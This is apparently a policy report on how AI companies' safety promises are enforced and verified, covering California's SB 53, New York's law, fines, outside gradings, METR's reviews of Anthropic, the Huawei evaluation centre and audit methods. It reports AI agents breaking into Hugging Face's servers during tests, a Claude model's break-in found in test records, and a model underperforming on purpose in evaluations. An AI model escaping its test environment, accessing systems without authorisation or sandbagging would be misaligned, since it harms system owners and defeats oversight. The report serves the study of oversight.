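A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

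### Internal use and the summer's break-ins

Both states require the framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. California's law expressly includes the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and the law has no exemption for pre-release testing like the one that complicates the Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic.

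Even if the Hugging Face break-in was not a reportable incident, California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published the framework six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. It covers internal use only "in some cases", so the company could argue that it did not cover the July tests.

The duty to send summaries is limited. It applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify how often a company must carry one out. In California the company can also replace the three-month interval with a reasonable schedule of its own, whereas in New York it needs the regulator's agreement. The summaries are confidential in both states, and California exempts them from its public records law, so customers and researchers will not see them.

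An attorney general also has to find out that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power to demand a model's weights and source code. It relies more on insiders, protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

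Insiders know things that published frameworks leave out. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of model testing months before the break-in and that executives ignored them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

New York has adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Besides loss of control, the definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

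The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. A hiring tool that wrongly turned away a million applicants would be outside the definition, however large the total loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage either. These limits keep the laws focused on disasters, which is defensible for rules that apply to only a few developers. But they leave most of what companies promise under "fairness" or "no misuse" to other laws.

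The definition of a reportable incident has a more surprising gap, because it covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if the access results in death or bodily injury. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not be a critical safety incident on this ground if nobody was hurt. The company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, but the company might not have to tell the state if they were stolen. California's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which also includes theft that causes property damage.

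The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in their length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, a term SB 53 does not define. Under the text of New York's law published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. If engineers find strong evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday the 1st that a model escaped their control and injured someone, the developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday the 4th, even if the investigation has barely begun. Its report to California is due by the 16th, or later if it persuades the state that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

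### How much a broken promise costs

A company with a turnover of $50 billion earns California's maximum fine of $1 million in about ten and a half minutes.

| Rule | Maximum | Share of a $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York, per repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

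New York's penalty clause, as reproduced in a later State Senate bill, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, although DWT describes the fines as "starting at $1 million".

California would have to penalize 1,500 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum fine. It is unclear how a court would count violations. A company that releases a model without a test its framework requires may have committed one violation, or one for every day the model stays on sale. Even a year of daily violations would bring penalties of only $365 million, about a quarter of the EU maximum.

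Suppose the missing test would take a week and the new model will bring in $10 million a day. Waiting would cost $70 million, while the fine for not waiting is at most $1 million if the court counts one violation. A company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine. The official finding that the company broke its own safety rules matters more than the amount of the fine, because customers, insurers and opposing lawyers could all use it.

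### Other ways a promise can bind

A company's promise can have legal force even if no statute requires the company to adopt a framework. Suppose a developer's website states, "We test every model for cyberattack skills before release", and the developer then releases one untested.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The prohibition covers press releases and interviews as well as the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer that fully meant to test the model could defend the original sentence. Its defence would be much weaker if it left the sentence on its website after the release. The prohibition also gives the White House accord some indirect force. Missing the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor breaks no law, but a large developer that falsely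 claimed to have hired one could be liable in California.

Consumer protection law works in a similar way and covers far more companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. For decades it has used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and the large penalties come when a company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an FTC order from 2012. It is unclear whether the FTC wants to play this role for AI safety. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball points out that he left out the FTC.

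A business customer can also write the promise into its contract. The contract should cite a dated edition of the framework, because a clause that refers only to "the supplier's current framework" lets the supplier loosen its obligations by editing a web page. If the supplier breaks the promise, the customer can claim for its own losses, usually up to a cap. A hospital whose supplier skipped a promised test would have a claim, but another company attacked by the untested model would normally have none.

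Under securities law, which protects investors, a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for false statements that matter to an investor's decision, including statements about safety. This liability is becoming more relevant as AI developers prepare to list their shares. It also encourages companies to warn of risks frankly, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk they knew of when they bought. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus describes its technology as a possible source of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect the company from claims by its shareholders but does not help people harmed by the technology.

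All of these routes work poorly against general statements. American courts treat some corporate language as "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected claims that investors had based partly on a health insurer's broad statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance. Huawei's guarantee that security comes before commercial interests would probably also count as puffery.

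### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball, citing Wired, reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

The suit does not depend on OpenAI having broken a promise. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the private plaintiffs are relying on the hacking statute, which lets the owners of affected computers or data sue for their losses. The statute generally requires that the defendant knowingly accessed a system without permission, and the main dispute will probably be whether OpenAI did. OpenAI can argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing at the time. The plaintiffs can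 point to the warning signs in May and the company's decision to resume the tests in July.

The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. SB 53 has no rule on this, but since January 2026 another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiffs still have to prove every element of the hacking claim.

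There has been less public enforcement. New York's law has not taken effect, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. California's first annual report on critical incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymous, combined figures, so it might show, for example, that developers reported five incidents, but not which developers reported them.

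SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own rules, so ambiguous rules help the company defend itself and might make a case hard to win. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

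### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model that refuses 92% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Alder's framework requires a refusal rate of at least 95% before release, while Birch's requires "safeguards proportionate to the risk". Under a law that binds companies to their own frameworks, Alder can be fined, while Birch, whose model is no safer, has a good argument that it complied. This gives Alder a reason to delete the number from its framework.

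Critics of American privacy law have long made a similar complaint, that punishing companies for breaking their privacy policies led them to write policies that promise very little. AI frameworks already partly fit this pattern, since OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have other reasons for keeping their voluntary and legal documents separate, but they now also have an incentive to keep their firmest promises out of the documents they wrote for regulators.

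Separating the documents may not give full protection. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description whatever OpenAI calls it, so an attorney general could argue that the company must comply with both documents. No court has ruled on this.

The usual reply to the objection is that the law specifies what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires Birch to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, so Birch could not leave them out altogether. But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each required subject, so a weak or loosely worded threshold can still satisfy the requirement.

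Publicity is another check. If Alder deletes its 95% rule, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and journalists can compare the versions. Read literally, though, the law would let Alder change the rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general might argue, more sensibly, that the published version binds Alder until it publishes a new one.

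Audits help to the extent that the framework gives the auditor something to test. An auditor can establish that Alder's model refused 92% of requests, which is below 95%. It can also check that Birch has safeguards, but whether they are "proportionate" is a matter of judgement, and Birch pays the auditor who makes it. Auditors may still improve the wording over time, because they will ask what a criterion means before they sign a conclusion about it.

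Minimum standards set by the state would answer the objection most directly. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original RAISE Act, introduced a bill to require them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the new oversight office to adopt minimum standards for large developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. If those standards included a refusal rate, Birch would have to meet it too. Choosing a sensible number is difficult, as Anthropic found when it had to drop a safety margin it could not measure. A regulator can correct a bad number more quickly than a legislature can, which is a good reason to leave the figures to regulations.

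## What outside checks of company promises have found

A law that holds a company to its own framework works only if someone can check whether the company follows that framework. Most people who have tried to check have had to rely on what companies publish. In 2026, reviewers at the evaluation organisation METR also saw internal documents from Anthropic. For about a decade, British inspectors read Huawei's source code, though they were examining network equipment, not AI.

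### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more firms joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

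Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 firms. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the White House's own wording. Weight security, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits who can reach the weights. A firm earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that the answer was yes.

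Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team then settled the rest. Agreement of 76% is not high for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing at random with the same share of passes would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues partly blame the commitments, which are often vague. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

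OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67% and IBM 53%. The other nine firms scored 50% or less, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. They may do more than the other firms or only document more of what they do.

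The lowest average for any commitment was 17%, for weight security. Eleven firms scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. (One passage of the study puts the average at 22.9%, but this must be a mistake. If 11 firms have no points and nobody has more than two, the other five can have at most 10 of the 48 points, or 20.8%.)

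### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company left its weights unprotected. The firms had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did it, and a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Some firms also had little to protect, since Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models and Scale AI mainly prepared training data for other developers.

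Still, secrecy does not fully excuse the scores of zero. On each of the three questions, at least one company passed, so companies can publish something about weight security without revealing their defences. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, each disclosed that they had a secure research environment and rules on access.

A company's silence is better evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. Eight firms scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. These zeros probably mean that the firms had no suitable scheme, because a company that runs one has a strong reason to advertise it. A reward scheme attracts reports only if people know about it.

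High scores can also be misleading. The 16 firms averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, and 14 got full marks, but eight of the 16 did not make models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

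The scores are now almost two years out of date. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and signatories of the EU code of practice must explain their security measures to the AI Office. These rules have given regulators more information than they have given the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, could not assess how well companies protect their weights because companies rarely disclose this.

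Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, apply only to the companies they suit, and let the public verify the result, for example through a report from each company after six months. The White House accord of September 2026 is more precise, at least now that the companies have agreed on dates for hiring auditors, but it is less clear what the public will learn from those auditors.

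### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

In May 2024, 16 organisations made a simpler promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and by either of two 2025 counts, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had clearly done what they promised. In March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 signatories with a framework and six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It put IBM and Samsung in between, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In November,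 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese ones. The two counts match if IBM and Samsung are counted as failures.

Compliance looks worse when every part of the promise is counted. The Midas Project (2025) did this when the deadline arrived and found that most of the original 16 firms had fallen short on at least one part. Firms without frameworks have made little progress. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Mistral may have one that isn't public, because it has signed the EU code, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework.

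Counting frameworks also doesn't measure whether companies have kept the firmest Seoul commitment, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Each of the four has published a framework, so each is counted as having kept its promise. Under Anthropic's present policy, the promise to delay no longer applies if the company is in a close race with careless rivals. I find this hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

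### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a research non-profit, has graded the frameworks' contents in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. Scores run from 0% for a subject the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

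Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Almost none described a way to look for unforeseen kinds of danger.

These scores are low partly because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. To see what was already feasible for AI companies, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median, which a company could reach by copying the best clauses from its rivals.

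The Future of Life Institute had seven experts give letter grades to nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence within an area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | SaferAI's framework score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's framework grade, July 2026 |
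|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The columns measure different things. Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contained about a third of what SaferAI would expect from a mature, dangerous industry, not that the company broke two-thirds of its promises. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the company removed most of its commitment to pause. The July 2026 grade reflects that change, and one panel member thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still came first, largely because its framework is the most detailed.

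The two framework gradings do not independently confirm each other, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence. Both organisations also have potential conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third, with a score of 24%. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. Neither indicator affects the framework grades in the table. SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them for favouritism.

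The bigger problem is that both organisations have to rely on what the companies say about their own practices. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of how far a company's practice can differ from its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained them.

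Companies' survey answers can add facts missing from their frameworks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so OpenAI opened itself to a criticism that the others avoided.

Gradings like these encourage companies to make their promises more precise, but a law that fines a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to be vague. A safety team that wants a better grade may therefore have to argue with the company's lawyers. None of the three studies covers Huawei, Tencent or ZTE, so those companies don't face even this pressure to be precise.

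### What METR saw at Anthropic

A reviewer with access to internal documents can test a company's reasoning as well as its wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The company argued that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in many of the remaining cases.

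Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report and none of the data behind it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

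The reason for the agreement matters because a finding that a model is safe only because it cannot do much damage gives little assurance about the next, more capable model. The reassurance would last longer if it rested on the developer having reliable ways to detect bad behaviour. Anthropic also lists among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would weaken the argument METR found most convincing.

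Access to the internal version of the report changed the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the part of the same report that deals with AI automating research. It draws on extensive non-public data, and METR had much more material than for its first review. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but it disputed Anthropic's answer on whether they had crossed the early warning threshold in the company's own policy. METR thought it plausible that they already had.

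Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In a note accompanying the review in May (METR, 2026), METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In March, Anthropic had already revised a separate report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. A reviewer who sees a draft can get the text changed before it is published and graded by outsiders.

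Preparing for an outside check can also turn up problems before the reviewer has read anything. In August 2026, while collecting records of test runs for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the company's own search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in by a Claude model. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

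The terms of access have improved. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company not to use these powers. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access"; 春夏冬, 2026) reports that since 15 October six METR staff have had nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material affected its findings.

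Few other developers have allowed anything similar. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. All four companies took part by choice, and METR had no power to examine one that refused.

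### The Huawei evaluation centre in Britain

British inspectors had deeper access to Huawei's products than METR's October reviewers had to Anthropic's models. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in 2010 under an agreement between the company and the UK government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in British phone and broadband networks. From 2014 an oversight board that included government officials reported on the centre every year. The centre examined routers, base stations and similar equipment, so its findings are not direct evidence about Huawei's AI.

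The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was an unusual mix of outside check and company department. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), it was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to a company whose indirect parent was Huawei. Its security-cleared staff could read the source code of products sold in Britain and test the equipment for flaws. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The audit found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, which covers the 2020 edition of the board's report.

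In its 2016 annual report, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In its 2018 report, the board could offer "only limited assurance" that this would remain true in the long term.

One reason was that the inspectors could not show that the code they had read was the code running in the networks. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. To check a binary, an inspector can compile the reviewed source code and compare the result with that binary. But the two files may differ for harmless reasons, for example because the compiler records the build time or the manufacturer used a slightly different version of a software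 library. The inspector then cannot tell a harmless difference from a hidden change.

The remedy is a repeatable build, in which the same source code always produces an identical binary. Capacity Media quotes the board as saying that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, wanted this for every Huawei product used in Britain. Until Huawei could provide it, even a perfect review of the source code could not have established what the equipment was running.

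The remote attestation that Huawei now offers on its AI chips also cannot show which source code produced the binary on the chip, so the customer still needs either a repeatable build or trust in Huawei.

The inspectors also found that Huawei did not sufficiently control the software it took from other suppliers, including security-critical components. Some of that software was due to lose long-term support in 2020, after which its supplier might no longer fix newly discovered flaws, even though operators expected to use the equipment for years.

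In 2019 the board reported further significant problems in Huawei's engineering and again gave only limited assurance. The journalists Li and Soo reported that it did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. Attackers can exploit a flaw whether it was deliberate or careless, however. The finding also does not rule out a deliberate backdoor, which would be hard to find among so many ordinary mistakes.

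Huawei responded by promising to transform its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion over five years. But in its 2020 report, the board described a flaw of "national significance" and, according to Converge Digest, said it had yet to see anything that gave it confidence that Huawei could complete the programme. In its 2021 report, the board acknowledged "considerable progress" in some areas but found "no overall improvement" in software engineering and cybersecurity quality over three years, as Total Telecom reported.

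By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. In July 2020 it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was new American sanctions, not the centre's findings. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and the NCSC no longer thought it could vouch for products built with replacements. The 2021 report appears to be the last the board published. The government does not seem to have announced what happened afterwards to the centre, which will have little left to inspect as operators remove the equipment.

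### What each kind of access can establish

The differences are easiest to see with one promise, a hypothetical internal rule that "only listed engineers may open the weights, and the security team reviews the access log every month".

| What the checker can see | What the checker could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents, as in the White House study and the framework gradings | Whether the company has made the promise, and whether it has since weakened it | Whether anybody follows it |
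| An internal report, as in METR's October review | Whether the company's account of its controls is convincing, and what it left out of the public version | Whether the account is accurate |
| Internal data and systems, as METR's six staff now have at Anthropic | Whether the list and the logs exist, and whether the monthly reviews took place | Whether someone got around the logging |
| Source code, as at the Huawei centre | Whether the access software would keep out engineers who are not on the list | Whether the servers run that version of the software |
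| Source code and a repeatable build | Whether the servers run the software that the checker reviewed | Whether a listed engineer has copied the weights, or the reviewer overlooked a flaw |

An inspector would learn less from an AI model's source code than from a router's. A router does what its code specifies, so a skilled reader can in principle find a hidden instruction. Most of a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read line by line. Even after confirming that a company is running the model it claims to run, an inspector would still have to test the model to learn whether it follows instructions hidden in an email.

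## What independent verification would involve

Most of the outside checks so far have lacked some of the evidence they needed. Independent verification is a check of a company's claim against a stated criterion by a party that does not depend on the result. It needs:

- a claim that could turn out to be false, which rules out "we take security seriously"
- a criterion that settles, before the check begins, what counts as a pass
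- evidence, preferably records that a machine made at the time and not statements that staff wrote for the checker
- access to that evidence, including the parts the company would rather not show
- a checker who understands the subject and gains or loses nothing by the result
- a published conclusion that states how confident the checker is and what the check left out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or an organisation. An auditor can verify how much computing power a training run used, but has to evaluate how well the finished model resists attack. The paper is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers so far. Several of its co-authors are interested parties because they work for organisations that assess AI models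 or might be hired to audit them.

### Four kinds of check

People use "audit" loosely for activities that produce different kinds of evidence. Model testers give a model tasks or attack it, and record what it does. Process auditors check whether staff did what the company's rules require. Certification bodies check whether a company has a working system for managing its risks. Regulators check whether a company has obeyed the law, and they can demand evidence it would not volunteer.

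To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers and which of the standard's 38 listed controls apply, and gives reasons for any it omits. An outside certification body then examines the management system and issues a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

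The certificate is useful evidence that someone is responsible and that problems are recorded and followed up. But the standard sets no minimum test score for a model. A company could record that attackers hijack its assistant in half of all tests, appoint a manager to improve this, review progress every year, and keep its certificate. Customers should also check the scope, because a certificate for a firm's cloud business does not cover the assistant on its phones.

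| Kind of check | Security | Controllability | Deployment assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Whether the attacks tried succeed, but not whether others would | Whether the system stops in the situations tried | Whether it refuses the misuses tried, but not what customers do with it |
| Auditing a process | Whether staff followed the rules on access and review | Whether somebody had the authority to intervene and used it in time | Whether staff reviewed proposed uses and acted on breaches |
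| Certifying a management system | Whether the company has procedures for security risks | Whether it has assigned responsibility for oversight | Whether it has a procedure for assessing effects on people |
| Inspection by a regulator | Any of these, where the law imposes a duty | The same | The same |

The weakness of relying on a regulator for verification is that it may never inspect. In the EU, providers of most high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so it is not independent.

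### Checking a release rule by sampling

Suppose a developer claims that it releases no model before the model passes its security review. An auditor can check this claim with ordinary methods, because each release either followed a pass or did not.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a release. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many versions at once, such as previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A company might list 5 releases a year if it counts only public launches, but 400 if it counts every version that anyone outside the training team can use. The longer list is better, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to launch.

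The auditor, not the company, then draws 60 entries at random from the complete list. For each entry, the auditor compares the signed approval with the server log that shows when the model first went live. If users had access at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the reviewer approved the model at 2 p.m. that day, the company broke its rule. The auditor also compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file with that of the released file, because the company may have reviewed one version and released another.

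Suppose all 60 records are in order. If the company broke its rule in a share *p* of its releases, the chance that 60 random records would show no breach is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. For *p* = 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A breach rate of 5% or more would therefore have produced such a clean sample less than one time in twenty, and the auditor can give roughly 5% as the upper bound at 95% confidence. There is a shortcut for samples with no breaches, which is to divide 3 by the sample size:

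| Records checked, none in breach | Upper bound on the breach rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3/60, or 5% |
| 300 | 3/300, or 1% |
| 3,000 | 3/3,000, or 0.1% |

A rate of 5% would still allow 20 unreviewed releases out of 400, and the company claimed there were none. A single breach among the 60 sampled releases would raise the upper bound to about 7.7%, but it would also disprove the claim. If one bad release could do great harm, sampling is a poor way to save effort. A program can compare all 400 approvals with the logs in minutes, so the auditor can concentrate on investigating mismatches and checking whether anyone could have altered the logs. If the approvals are on paper or in emails, the auditor could check every release of the most capable models and sample the rest.

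This check is reliable only if the list of releases is complete. Suppose staff left off 50 urgent releases, none of which had been reviewed. The auditor samples the 400 listed releases, finds nothing wrong and reports a breach rate below 5%, when the true rate is 50 out of 450, or 11%. Checking more entries from the same list would not reveal the missing releases. The auditor also has to pick models running on the company's servers and look them up on the list. Records of computing use can also reveal undisclosed models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically hard, and that auditors with limited access will mostly have to trust the company's figures.

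Even a perfect result would show only that the reviews came first. If the security review is a ten-minute form, every model can pass it on time and still be easy to attack. To learn whether the review is effective, someone has to test models that passed it.

### Why "the system remains controllable" is harder

An auditor cannot test the claim "the system remains controllable" by random sampling, because the claim covers situations that have not happened yet and there is no list of cases to sample from. There is also no agreed criterion for a pass.

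If a company ran 60 shutdown drills and reported that the system stopped every time, the same arithmetic would give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, but only for situations like the drills. People worry about an agent that is working around its limits, and a scheduled drill on an idle system is a poor substitute for that situation. A capable model may also recognise the drill. Sampling works on release records because reading a record doesn't change it, whereas a model can underperform on purpose, as OpenAI found with Astra.

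The claim also goes out of date, because developers constantly change the filters, instructions, tools and permissions around a model. Brundage and colleagues note that a modest change, such as giving the model a new tool, can materially alter the risk. They propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

What an auditor can do is replace the broad claim with narrower ones:

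| Narrower claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The stop command ends every process an agent has started within 60 seconds | Unannounced drills on working systems, timed from the server logs |
| Staff pause the activity after a severe alert unless they show within 30 minutes that it is false | Every entry in the alert log |
| Agents under test cannot reach the internet | Attempts by specialists to get out, and the network's own records |
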